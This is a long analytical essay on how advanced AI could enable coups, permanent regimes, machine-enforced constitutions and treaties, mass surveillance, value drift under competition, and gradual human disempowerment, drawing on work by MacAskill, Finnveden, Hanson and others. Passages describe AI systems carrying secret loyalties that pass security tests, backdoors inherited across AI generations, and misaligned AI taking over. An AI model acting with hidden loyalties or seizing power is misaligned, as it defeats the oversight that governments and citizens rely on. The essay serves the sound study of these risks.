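Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy:

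- A president or general replaces human staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. When he orders a coup, nobody is left to refuse.
- The leaders of an AI company build a secret loyalty into systems that they sell to the state. The army's robots pass every security test and later turn on the government.
- A few officials or executives get sole access to AI that is far better than any human at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking. They use it to gain power step by step until they can take the rest by force.

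Most of the proposed remedies would put people or machines back in a position to refuse orders. Developers could train AI systems not to help with coups, auditors could check them for secret loyalties, and governments could buy military AI from several independent suppliers. Robots that reliably refused illegal orders might protect a democracy better than human soldiers, who often obey them. But copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, whereas human officers can waver one at a time.

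The companies that make AI could also refuse. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War a warning shot for the dangers of concentrated power. But a supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, because a government may be able to find another supplier or build its own systems.

Power could become concentrated without a coup, and so without any order that soldiers could refuse. Rose Hadshar described one path in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization. In her scenario, elections continue, and the candidate who offers voters the most attractive benefits wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everybody else believes.

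All of this is far from control of the whole world, because someone who seized one country would still face all the others. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and no company earns as much as 1% of world output.

### A constitution that machines enforce

The purpose of automated government need not be to keep one person in charge. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a dominant power could make a constitution last indefinitely:

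1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means to enforce it. The AGI could run the country directly. Alternatively, every military and police machine could follow the constitution itself and consult the AGI when the text was unclear or in dispute. The machines would also watch for anyone trying to build forces that didn't obey the constitution.
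3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights in several places.
4. It regularly reloads the original AGI to check that the working versions, which keep learning, still have the same goals.

Suppose the constitution limits presidents to two terms, and a president orders the police to arrest the opposition so that she can serve a third. The police machines refuse and remove her from office. If the constitution also allows amendments by a two-thirds vote, the machines enforce whatever such a vote decides. Finnveden and colleagues similarly write that a state might be able to prevent every revolution and still let its population change the system by voting.

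The second step is the most dangerous politically, because human soldiers and officials can refuse to hand over their weapons and offices before it but can't take them back afterwards. Any mistake in the text or in the AGI's training would then be much harder to correct.

Perfect enforcement would also remove a kind of discretion that human legal systems have always had. In the 1850s, some juries in the northern United States refused to convict people who had helped slaves escape, although the law was clear. A century later, juries in the South acquitted white men who had murdered black people. Machines that always enforced the law would have prevented both kinds of verdict.

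A single country could build such a system without dominating the world. MacAskill thinks the system could last indefinitely if the country later became dominant or could permanently keep its share of global power.

### Undying rulers and designed citizens

To show how a personal dictatorship might last, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had copied his mind onto a computer in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. He could then have lived on and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could persist indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

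The copies might be a bigger problem than he allows. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many human goals are about oneself, so copies of the same person can come into conflict when each pursues its own happiness. Each Stalin would probably want to give the orders himself, and each would know exactly how the others treated rivals. An AI that only wanted the original Stalin to rule would make a safer general, but it wouldn't be a close copy of Stalin.

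A single undying ruler avoids that problem, and the succession problem too. MacAskill uses Mary I of England as an example of a ruler who tried to entrench her beliefs. She had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She died in 1558, after reigning for five years, and her sister Elizabeth outlawed the Mass the following year. A ruler who expected to live for thousands of years would also have a more selfish reason to make the regime last, because she would be there to enjoy it.

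MacAskill expects people in a future dictatorship to support it sincerely, unlike the resentful subjects of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Most new beings will probably be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, and parents or governments may eventually be able to choose the preferences of human children too. A dictator who was certain that citizens would never rebel wouldn't need to watch them. But that certainty would be hard to get, because designed citizens would keep learning and their goals might drift, as any learning machine's might.

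Biological populations would also change slowly. About half the people alive today are over 30, so children designed from now on would take roughly three decades to become a majority. If nobody died, it would take about 60 years at the current rate of 130 million births a year. A regime that ended aging would therefore have undesigned citizens for much longer, unless it changed them too.

Designing people could freeze a society's morals even if nobody wanted a dictatorship. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new generation grows up with better ideas. If moral progress works the same way, parents who all gave their children the approved opinions of the day would stop it, even without intending to.

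People might also choose to make their own beliefs and loyalties permanent. MacAskill gives the examples of a religious zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his faith, whatever the evidence, and a party member who proves her loyalty by making it irrevocable. Some changes would leave a person with no motive to undo them, such as choosing to want to obey a particular teacher and to want to keep that desire.

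A regime might benefit most from using this on its own rulers. Members of a junta who couldn't trust one another could all make themselves unable to plot. But whoever went first would be vulnerable to the others, so they would need a way to change everyone at once and check that it had worked. Fixing beliefs would also be riskier than fixing preferences. A ruler with a permanent preference for socialism could still notice a famine, but a permanent belief that collective farms always succeed would keep a ruler from noticing one.

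### The cost of watching everyone

Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme form of surveillance, in which a separate loyal AGI constantly watches each person who might be disloyal. They estimated that computing hardware roughly equal to a human brain, eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, cost about $10 an hour to rent in 2022. At that rate, watching 8 billion people for all 8,760 hours of a year would cost about $700 trillion. World output in 2022 was about $100 trillion.

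| Fall in price since 2022 | Price per hour | Yearly cost for 8 billion people | Share of 2022 world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $700 trillion | 700% |
| 10-fold | $1 | $70 trillion | 70% |
| 100-fold | 10 cents | $7 trillion | 7% |
| 1,000-fold | 1 cent | $0.7 trillion | 0.7% |

The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, according to figures that Finnveden and colleagues cite. At those rates, a thousandfold fall takes between 12 and 39 years. Four years of this trend would bring the 2022 price down to between $1 and $5 an hour by 2026, and the yearly bill for constant human-level surveillance of everyone to between roughly $70 trillion and $340 trillion. These are extrapolations, not market prices, and a chip shortage can keep rental prices high even while chips improve. On any of these figures, such surveillance is still far too expensive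 in 2026.

Energy would also be a problem. Eight A100s use about 3.2 kilowatts, so 8 billion such sets would need 26 trillion watts, more than the roughly 18 trillion humanity uses now. Watchers as efficient as a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, would need about 1% of humanity's current energy use.

But few governments would need a separate watcher for every citizen. In 1989, the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in a country of 16 million, or about one for every 60 people. One AGI for every 60 people would have cost about $12 trillion a year at the 2022 price, and simple programs could do much of the routine listening. Surveillance alone can't stop protests, however. The Stasi knew a great deal about the protesters, but in Leipzig nobody gave the order to stop them.

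Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government might have to prevent only a few things, chiefly weapons of mass destruction, rival armies and unauthorized departures into space. Watching for those would take far less work than watching every conversation. But even a system that wrongly accused each person only once in a million days would make 8,000 false accusations a day in a population of 8 billion. More machines could investigate the accusations, but the government might not care enough to have them do it.

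Other AI systems would be harder to watch than humans. A loyal AI may not understand what a more capable one is doing, so the government might have to own the best AI in the world or ban anything better. With that condition, I think the claim that surveillance will become affordable is sound if computing keeps getting cheaper or machines make the world much richer. But affordable surveillance might still miss some plots.

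### Treaties between machine armies

Machines could enforce an agreement without a single ruler or world government. MacAskill suggests that two countries could align all their military and police machines with a treaty, if each could verify that the other had done so.

Machines that enforce agreements could solve what political scientists call a commitment problem. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 units, and a war would cost each of them 15. Country A has a 70% chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth 70 − 15 = 55 to A and 30 − 15 = 15 to B. Both would do better with a deal that gives A 60 and B 40. But B is growing, and in ten years A's chance of winning will be only 30%. Fighting will then be worth just 15 to A, so B could break the deal and demand as much as 85. A knows this and may attack now. If machines that neither side could redirect enforced the 60–40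 split, neither would have a reason to fight.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest that countries with different values could design AI systems that embody a compromise and give those systems enough military power to enforce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes another version, in which independent "treaty bots" would enforce the agreement from outside. Countries could also make binding threats on their own, such as a promise to retaliate after an attack even if retaliation would hurt them too. Such a threat might prevent a war or guarantee one, depending on whether the other side believed it.

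Inspectors would have to understand an AI system's weights well enough to find hidden loyalties, which nobody can do today. They would also have to find machines the other side had never declared. A small hidden force might not matter if the treaty's own army were much larger. But a secret factory that doubled its stock of robots every year could turn 1,000 into a million in ten years, so inspections would have to be frequent.

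If neither country had asked for an exit clause, machines might go on enforcing a treaty that both regretted. MacAskill notes that countries could find machine-enforced treaties useful without making them permanent. An expiry date would prevent such lock-in, but the commitment problem would return as that date approached.

### How a regime could outrun its risks

A regime could reach MacAskill's lock-in escape velocity by using each period in power to secure a longer one. Whether it succeeds depends on how quickly its risks shrink. Suppose a regime's first term lasts ten years, each later term lasts twice as long as the one before, and the chance of losing power in the first term is 5%. The first seven terms would cover 1,270 years, and the first 17 would cover about 1.3 million.

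| Risk of losing power | Survival for 1,270 years | Survival for 1.3 million years | Survival forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every decade | 0.1% | Almost 0 | 0 |
| 5% in every term | 70% | 42% | 0 |
| 5% in term 1, then 5%/2, 5%/3, 5%/4 and so on | 88% | 84% | 0 |
| 5% in term 1, halving with each later term | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With a constant 5% risk per decade, the regime has only a 0.6% chance of lasting 1,000 years. It has a chance of lasting forever only if the risks for all the terms add up to a finite number. In the last row the sum is 5% + 2.5% + 1.25% and so on, which never exceeds 10%. The chance of ever losing power can't be greater than that sum, so the regime has at least a 90% chance of lasting forever. In the third row the risks also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the regime must eventually fall.

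For a regime to last a million years, the sum of its risks needn't be finite. If each term were twice as long as the last and carried a 5% risk of collapse, the regime would almost certainly fall eventually, but its chance of survival wouldn't drop below 1% until the 90th term, more than 10^28 years away.

Keeping the risk at 5% per term is still extremely demanding. The 17th term lasts 655,360 years, so the yearly risk during it would have to be about 1 in 13 million. Any danger that the regime couldn't reduce would set a minimum yearly risk. If one such danger had a one-in-a-million chance each year of ending the regime, the last row's probability of surviving 1.3 million years would fall from 90% to about 24%, and the regime could not survive forever.

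MacAskill expects the doubling to start because rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves. That argument is convincing for the first few terms, but it gives little reason to think that a government can keep doubling the period over which it foresees every threat. The historical samples of states also show no sign that risk falls as states age.

Finnveden and colleagues also argue that many of the burdens of stability, such as rebuilding a government so that inspectors can continuously check its AI systems, come at the beginning. Once a government had taken these on to get through the next few decades, another tenfold increase in stability might take little extra effort. It also wouldn't have to decide at the start which values to make permanent. The researchers acknowledge that other burdens could grow instead.

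### Whether lock-in is only a matter of time

The argument that every society must eventually enter lock-in assumes a steady yearly chance of entry and no way out. It can survive without the second assumption. If a society enters them at a rate *a* and leaves at a rate *b*, then in the long run it spends a fraction

a / (a + b)

of its time in them. With entry at 0.1% a year and stable states that last 10,000 years on average, the fraction is 91%. If they last only a century, it is 9%. What the argument needs is therefore stable states that last much longer than the open periods between them, which is the very thing in dispute.

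The argument that a society will eventually enter a stable state is more vulnerable to a falling chance of entry. Suppose the chance is 0.1% a year in the first century and halves every century after that. The yearly rates then add up to only 0.2 over all time, so the society has an 82% chance, exp(−0.2), of never entering a stable state. A free society might therefore avoid dictatorship forever, by the same mathematics that might let a dictator survive every future rebellion. Finnveden and colleagues would count that lasting freedom as a kind of lock-in too.

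Even if the rate is constant, the argument doesn't show *which* stable state a society will enter. If the yearly chance is 0.02% for a permanent dictatorship and 0.08% for a permanent bill of rights, the society will end up with the bill of rights four times out of five, unless it goes extinct first. People could change these odds by making one route harder than another, even if they couldn't keep every route closed forever.

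### What machines wouldn't protect a ruler from

The people who command the machines could fall out with one another. Suppose five people share control, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a feud that destroys the regime. There are ten pairs, so the risk is about 0.1% a year, and the regime has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asked whether undying beings with conflicting values might fight until one wiped out another. The five could prevent this by having an AGI enforce an agreement among them, but they would then have to obey it too. A single ruler would avoid such feuds, but nobody could stop him from making a catastrophic mistake.

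Finnveden and colleagues worry more about hacking than about any other threat from inside a dominant government's territory. A flaw that would cause limited trouble in a world of many governments might bring down everything under a single one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that hackers who broke into a human army's computers could disable its equipment, but with an automated army they could take command of the army itself. Requiring two of three separately built command systems to agree would be safer than relying on one, but a ruler who wanted personal control might not trust the people who ran the other two.

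Machines may also serve someone other than the dictator from the start. A dictator who didn't build his own AI would depend on the engineers who did, and if each generation of AI designed the next, one secret loyalty could pass to every later system. The machines might even pursue goals of their own. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take over, because he would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily also use humans to control it. This risk is a good reason for a would-be dictator to hesitate, but a coup could still produce a lasting regime under a different ruler.

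Some rulers might not want permanence. A dictator could reflect on his values, give up power or leave later generations free to choose. MacAskill accepts this but thinks that people who seize power are more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. He adds that a better-intentioned ruler might think it reckless not to lock in her own values, because fascists could take over one day if she gave up control.

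A ruler who steps down can also be replaced by one who won't. The Roman emperor Diocletian retired in 305. Within two years his successors were fighting one another, and the wars went on until 324, when Constantine gained control of the whole empire, which he ruled until he died.

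## Competition between societies with different values

A regime that never falls can still lose nearly all its influence if its neighbors grow faster. The Shakers, a Christian sect, have kept their rule of celibacy for more than two centuries. Because of that rule, they could grow only by taking in converts and orphans, and their numbers in the United States fell from several thousand in the 1840s to a handful today. In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) contrasts them with Catholics, whose church forbids contraception.

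Robin Hanson thinks the same thing would happen to machines. In *On Value Drift* (2018), which Tomasik quotes in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, he accepts that engineers might protect an AI's values by storing them redundantly in small, separate parts. Each AI's values might then change much less than a human's do. But he expects the values of AIs as a whole to keep drifting, because some AIs will gain influence and others lose it. A society can decide not to compete, but Hanson argues in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that it must then accept that tendencies like its own will become a declining fraction of future behavior.

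### How small advantages add up

Suppose a society with unusual values holds a share *p* of the world's resources, and its holdings grow faster than everyone else's by *g* a year. After *t* years, the ratio of its share to everyone else's is

p(t) / (1 − p(t)) = [p(0) / (1 − p(0))] × exp(gt)

If a society starts with one millionth of all resources and grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else, it will hold half of all resources after about 14,000 years, when exp(0.001*t) equals a million. After another 14,000 years, everyone else's share will have fallen to about a millionth.

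| Yearly growth advantage | Years to go from a millionth to a half |
|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 1,400 |
| 0.1 points | 14,000 |
| 0.01 points | 140,000 |
| 0.001 points | 1.4 million |

A society's starting share matters much less than its growth advantage. With the same advantage, a society that began with a billionth of the total would need only 50% longer to catch up with the rest than one that began with a millionth. If two societies start out equal and neither is to become more than twice the size of the other within a million years, the gap between their growth rates must average less than 7 in 10 million per year. This is also the highest average yearly risk of ending that would give a society an even chance of lasting a million years.

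The spread of farming shows that competition can change how nearly everyone lives without anyone choosing the result. Assadi explains in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or start farming. Yet early farmers were sicker and worse fed, and most people would probably have voted against the change if they could have. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition produces and almost nobody would have chosen.

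Bostrom described a darker version in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). If minds run on computers, those that only work might displace those that spend time on friendship, art or play. At the extreme, minds might stop being conscious if consciousness didn't help them compete. Such changes could come quickly, because engineers can edit a program's goals directly, whereas human brains change slowly over generations. Tomasik therefore expects AGI to speed up value change unless somebody makes a vigorous effort to prevent it.

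Ruthless machines can spread even if no company wants them. If a negotiating program gets slightly better deals by bluffing, customers may buy more copies of it without knowing why it does well. Maarten Boudry, a philosopher quoted in a reader's comment on Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), thinks this worry overlooks who controls reproduction. Breeders decide which dogs have puppies, and they have mostly chosen friendly ones. Similarly, people decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they mostly want helpful ones.

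But breeders compete too. Poultry farmers never wanted lame chickens, yet they bred birds that grow so fast that many have trouble walking, because farmers with slower-growing birds made less money. Human control over AI would therefore prevent harmful selection only if the people in control could afford to turn down a profitable design. Heylighen adds that language models have no drive to compete for resources, since they don't have to keep themselves alive. That is a good reason to doubt that they will seek power on their own, but a variant can spread without such a drive, as wheat has done across more than 200 million hectares.

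Many practices survive today despite putting societies at a disadvantage, which may seem to contradict this argument. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. He gives two reasons why such practices might not last. Rich societies can sustain wasteful habits, but if resources are limited and populations keep growing, people may eventually return to bare subsistence. Technology also now changes so fast that no set of institutions has time to win before conditions change again. Technological maturity, which MacAskill and Finnveden and colleagues expect to end one kind of upheaval, would therefore also give one set of institutions time to win.

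### What would stop the process

The example of the 14,000-year takeover has a physical problem, because no economy can keep increasing its energy use for long. Total resources would have to stay roughly constant for nearly all of that time, so the faster-growing society could reach half of the total only by taking or buying what others already had. If every society could keep what it owned and chose to do so, the faster-growing society's higher potential growth rate would not increase its share.

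A society with secure property could still lose it slowly through trade. If it sold 0.1% of its land each year to pay for luxuries, it would have 37% left after 1,000 years. Its founders could forbid such sales, but someone would have to enforce the ban.

Property rights also do nothing to divide resources that nobody owns yet. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, worked out what competition for unclaimed resources would do to settlers in space. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up a colony and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis. The number of new colonies that each colony founds, on average, at the front of the expansion is

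G = N / A

where *N* is the number of seeds it launches and *A* is the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. Suppose *G* is 2. Some colonists could then launch sooner or aim farther, found fewer colonies and still pull ahead of the rest. Their descendants would become the new front, and others could overtake them in the same way. This stops only when *G* has fallen to 1 and nobody can go faster without dying out. By then, the settlers at the front are the ones who put everything into speed, whatever the first colonists wanted.

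Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, that nobody can enforce claims to empty oases, and that the process runs for a long time. *Space races* points out that his model involves many generations of short trips. If settlers instead covered enormous distances in one trip, competition would have few generations in which to change them. This particular race would end once settlers had claimed everything within reach.

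Assadi identifies three conditions that could stop competition more generally. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Separate powers could also agree to avoid them, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did in the 1970s. The fishers divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots and moved along one spot each day. They watched one another, so they needed no outside police. Finally, defense could be so much easier than attack that a society could ignore its rivals. Before long-distance sailing, the sea gave the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands this protection.

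Agreements between powerful states would be harder to police than agreements over fishing spots. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for a fictional disarmament treaty and had to hide cheating in it from expert judges. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a nuclear weapon, so a country could get credit for dismantling fakes.

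Assadi thinks competition would be hard to stop if all three conditions were missing, which gives a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gives each of these three a probability of 50% should put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5% or more. For that lower bound to fall below 1%, the three probabilities would have to average about 21%. The calculation leaves aside extinction and a takeover by uncontrolled AI. It also assumes that unrestrained competition changes values, which is open to dispute.

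A society can copy a rival's useful methods without adopting its values. After 1868, Japan's leaders imported Western guns, railways and factories under the slogan "Japanese spirit, Western techniques", and in 1905 Japan defeated Russia. If a new method makes a society grow 2 percentage points a year faster than the others, and they all copy it after 30 years, its holdings relative to theirs rise by a factor of only 1.8 and then stop rising. But adopting a rival's methods sometimes changes a society's values too. To build a modern army, Japan's government also abolished the privileges of the samurai, who had been among the main defenders of the old values.

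### Patient competitors

In *Why might the future be good?*, Christiano (2013) argued more generally that competition need not change values. Anyone who cares about the distant future has reasons to survive, gain resources and resist attack, whatever they ultimately want. Suppose one person wants a universe full of happy people and another wants a universe full of copies of himself. The first would expand just as fast as the second and spend her resources on happiness later, because spending everything on happiness now would let the second take over the stars. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, had made a similar argument about space in 2012.

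On this view, competition rewards patience, and patient agents can do equally well whether their aims are benevolent or tyrannical. Evolution has worked differently so far because most animals don't plan for distant consequences. An animal that gives up resources to help others, without a long-term plan, has less left for itself.

Tomasik thinks some altruism could plausibly survive, but he expects it to remain a minority value. Much of today's kindness comes from feelings rather than long-term strategy, and competition could remove it. Patient altruists would also have to compete with patient egoists, because someone who expects to live for billions of years has a selfish reason to care about what happens a million years from now. He is wary of clever theoretical arguments on either side, and his starting guess is that the mix of egoism and altruism in the far future will resemble the mix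 among powerful people today.

An altruistic society that saves to stay competitive must also decide when to start spending on its values. Suppose two societies each earn 5% a year on their wealth. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 2% of its wealth each year on making its people happy. If the society that spends starts with 99% of all wealth, it will have 1% after about 460 years. An altruistic society therefore can't safely start spending until the competition has ended. If the competition never ends, a world of altruistic societies that keep saving will look much like a world of selfish ones that do the same. Christiano's argument shows how values could survive competition, but they would shape the world only after secure borders, an agreement or a central authority had made it safe to stop competing.

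In 2014, Christiano suggested another reason the world's mix of values might stabilize. Today, much new wealth goes to workers, whose values the owners of capital don't control. If machines did the work and shared their owners' goals, someone who started with 1% of the world's resources might keep 1% as the economy grew.

Tomasik replies that investors have different luck, and that wars and revolutions redistribute property. Luck alone can have a large effect over time. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and the ratio between their holdings randomly rises or falls by about 1% a year. Each group's expected share is still half, as Christiano acknowledges, but after a million years there is about an 83% chance that one group owns more than 90% of the total. They could reduce this risk by holding the same investments, but Tomasik doubts that everyone would. Coalitions are also likely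 to form against particular owners, whose losses would not be random.

### What it costs to stay fixed

A society can make its values permanent without fixing its methods, which weakens the common objection that such a society will lose to rivals that can still change. The objection holds if the methods are fixed too, since an army ordered to use only the founders' weapons will eventually face a better-armed one. But a machine can keep the same final goal while changing its weapons, its factories and its beliefs about the world. If that goal never affects a decision during the competition, keeping it uses no resources except the memory that stores it.

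Many values do affect such decisions. If a society bans the copying of minds, a rival without the ban could make a million copies of its best engineer. A rule against lying or a right to leisure might also put a society at a disadvantage, and postponing these values would mean giving them up in the meantime. Competition is therefore a much greater threat to rules about how to act than to hopes for how the future will turn out.

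Protecting even a pure final goal puts a society at some disadvantage while machines keep improving. Suppose each generation of AI takes 12 months to design the next and makes it 10% more productive. A careful society spends a thirteenth month checking that the new machines share its goals, while a careless one skips the check. The careful society's productivity then grows about 0.7 points a year more slowly, and after about 310 years the careless society is ten times as productive. If the careful society could check each generation while working on the next, it would stay only about a month behind. This disadvantage would disappear at technological maturity, because there would be no better generation to build.

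This weakens Christiano's reply for the period before maturity. A society that accepts any powerful successor doesn't need to check whether its successors share its values, so competition may favor societies that care least about preserving their values. Tomasik also warns that competition may push AI systems to improve themselves quickly, even if their goals become less secure. Nobody knows whether these effects would outweigh the advantage that fixed goals can bring in bargaining, where a partner whose aims won't change is easier to trust.

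Tomasik leans towards thinking that lasting goal preservation is hard, though he says clever solutions might exist. One of his reasons is that a society of many agents may have no single set of goals to preserve. Its behavior comes from their interactions, as a market price does, and changes as its membership changes. A central government might force everyone to share the same goals, and he thinks this would be easier with software than with people.

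He also argues that, after billions of years of life, it would be very surprising if the values that lasted happened to be those of twenty-first-century humans. The argument is a fair starting point but gives limited support, because no earlier species could store its goals in error-corrected files or choose what its successors would want. It is stronger as a warning that a civilization's values may change beyond recognition before it fixes them, if it ever does.

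### Competition or central control

Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) reviews MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* and argues that the book confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids change. In the other, many actors compete until the fittest values become the most common. Hanson doubts that the first is likely. Firms, cities and nations also don't die of old age, yet their values often change greatly, and he is skeptical that one AI project would suddenly leap far ahead of everyone else.

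MacAskill wants to restrain the second process. In the passages that Hanson quotes, he argues that a society isn't morally better because it has more children or a faster-growing economy. He fears that without restraint, the future would go to the ideologies that built the strongest armies and suppressed all the others. He favors free speech, cultural diversity, and international norms or laws that would stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops a company from dominating a market. Ideally, he thinks, humanity would then work out what a good society is, over centuries if necessary, before doing anything irreversible. He recognizes a "lock-in paradox", since people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more complete lock-in of values.

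Hanson thinks a power that could limit competition between nations would be more dangerous than the competition itself, because it could also impose its own values. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than under competition. He suspects that many people want regulation because they believe they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose.

He also doubts that expert deliberation has driven much moral change. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he said that changes in values about work, family or death typically follow a fight between factions. He added that the winners then celebrate the result, and asked how far anyone should trust them.

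In his 2025 essay, Hanson raised a similar doubt about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI would develop strange goals and kill everyone. He thinks their reasoning would condemn any descendants who change, including human ones, because culture also changes people quickly. He adds that people might not have to exert all their influence at the start, since they could keep rewarding some behaviors and discouraging others for a long time. But they would need to keep enough power to do so.

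Hanson accepts that only central control could reliably stop competition from changing values. Hanson (2003) wrote on a mailing list that nobody could take over from evolution in the long run "short of a unified control over the universe". Hanson (2008) likewise held that the personalities of future space settlers would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated during a crucial era. In "On Value Drift" he calls the change in values that occurs without such control possibly lamentable, but a fact of life for now.

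Leaving competition alone might not prevent central control either, because one society could defeat the others. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%. A similar acceleration could take a country that already had 15% to perhaps 95%, and it could then conquer the rest. MacAskill's limits on size are meant to prevent such a victory. He compares them with antitrust law, but courts can break up a company because they have authority over it, and no court has that authority over the largest states. Other states would have to enforce the limits as a coalition or create the kind of authority that Hanson fears. Assadi also warns that efforts to stop competition might fail or create serious risks of their own.

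Which of the two dangers is greater depends partly on how fast competition works. Suppose a world authority has a 0.05% chance each year of being taken over by people who would use it to impose their values permanently. Over 1,000 years, the chance is 39%. Suppose instead that there is no authority, and a ruthless society starts with 1% of all resources. If its resources grow 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, it would have only 2.7% of the total after 1,000 years, and Hanson would be right to prefer competition. If they grow 2 points faster, it would have half of the total in 230 years, and MacAskill's case for restraint would be much stronger.

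A 2-point advantage could last that long only if rivals couldn't or wouldn't copy the ruthless society's methods, and if that society had plenty of unclaimed territory to expand into or could seize what others had. Societies with different values could coexist for a very long time without a world government if property is secure and useful methods spread quickly. But if territory goes to whoever grabs it first, Christiano's patient societies could keep their goals only by racing as hard as everyone else, and Hanson's prediction of continuing change would probably hold for any society that refused to race.

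## Whether humans keep their place once they are not needed

A machine-run society could last for a million years even if its humans were gone within the first century. It might last longer without them, because people vote to amend constitutions, join revolts and raise children who disagree with their parents. They also need farmland that machines could use for solar panels. If a constitution allows amendments by a two-thirds vote of the citizens, the easiest way to make the rest of it permanent is to take away their votes. So showing that such a society would be stable doesn't show that people would keep their income, rights or lives.

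### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the world even if no AI system ever seized power. Kulveit and colleagues say that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or boycotting a company. All three have also depended on human labor and thought, so they have had to keep people healthy, skilled and more or less willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate steering and is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

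In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Companies sell coffee because workers have wages to spend on it. If machines did the work, that money would go elsewhere, and companies would sell to whoever received it. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which gave governments a reason to build schools and extend the vote. Rulers who live on oil revenue have had less reason to listen to their citizens, and a government that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police might have even less. Ideas have also needed people to hold them, so an idea that ruined those people tended to die out with them, but machines could keep such an idea going.

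Each loss makes the others harder to repair. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. The citizens now depend on the government for their living, but the government no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because a problem in the economy has become a problem of keeping the state honest. The companies can also spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising to abolish the payment. All of this can happen without any machine disobeying instructions. A lobbying program that works as its client intends will produce arguments against the tax, and a hiring program that works as shareholders intend will stop hiring people.

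Competition puts pressure on companies and countries to replace people with machines. A company that insists on human managers may lose to one that doesn't, and the same goes for countries. Students may stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes the machines more necessary.

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) suggests how humans' loss of influence could become permanent. Governments might give their money and experts to the most visible crisis and neglect slow problems, until too few people understand the machines' decisions well enough to challenge them. This is speculative, and Sahoo supports it with a simulation rather than evidence from real governments.

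Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but decide very little. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions now reach a wider audience than before but who have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is booming. For example, a family with an income of $100 a day might spend $30 on food and housing. If its income doubled but machines bid up the price of land until food and housing cost ten times as much, the family would need $300 a day for them and have only $200.

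Oil states give good reason to think that people lose influence when their rulers stop needing them. They are weaker evidence that the loss would be permanent, because every past government that neglected its people still needed some of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes or a ban on AI while machines still relied on human technicians.

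### What work would pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy in which computers can do every job and the supply of computing keeps growing. People can still find work, but no employer will pay them more than it would cost to replace them with computing. For work that machines also do, the long-run wage is

W = A × C

where C is the amount of computing needed to do the worker's job and A is the value of what one more unit of computing can produce. If software could do an accountant's job on the brain-equivalent hardware that rented for about $10 an hour in 2022, her wage couldn't stay above that price, and a hundredfold fall would lower the limit to 10 cents.

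Wages would also become a tiny part of the economy. In Restrepo's model, their share of output can't exceed human brains' share of total computing power, human and machine. He cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers perform about 10^21. Once computers had a hundred times the computing power of 8 billion brains, wages could be at most about 1% of output. Reaching that point would take between 23 and 30 doublings of today's computing capacity.

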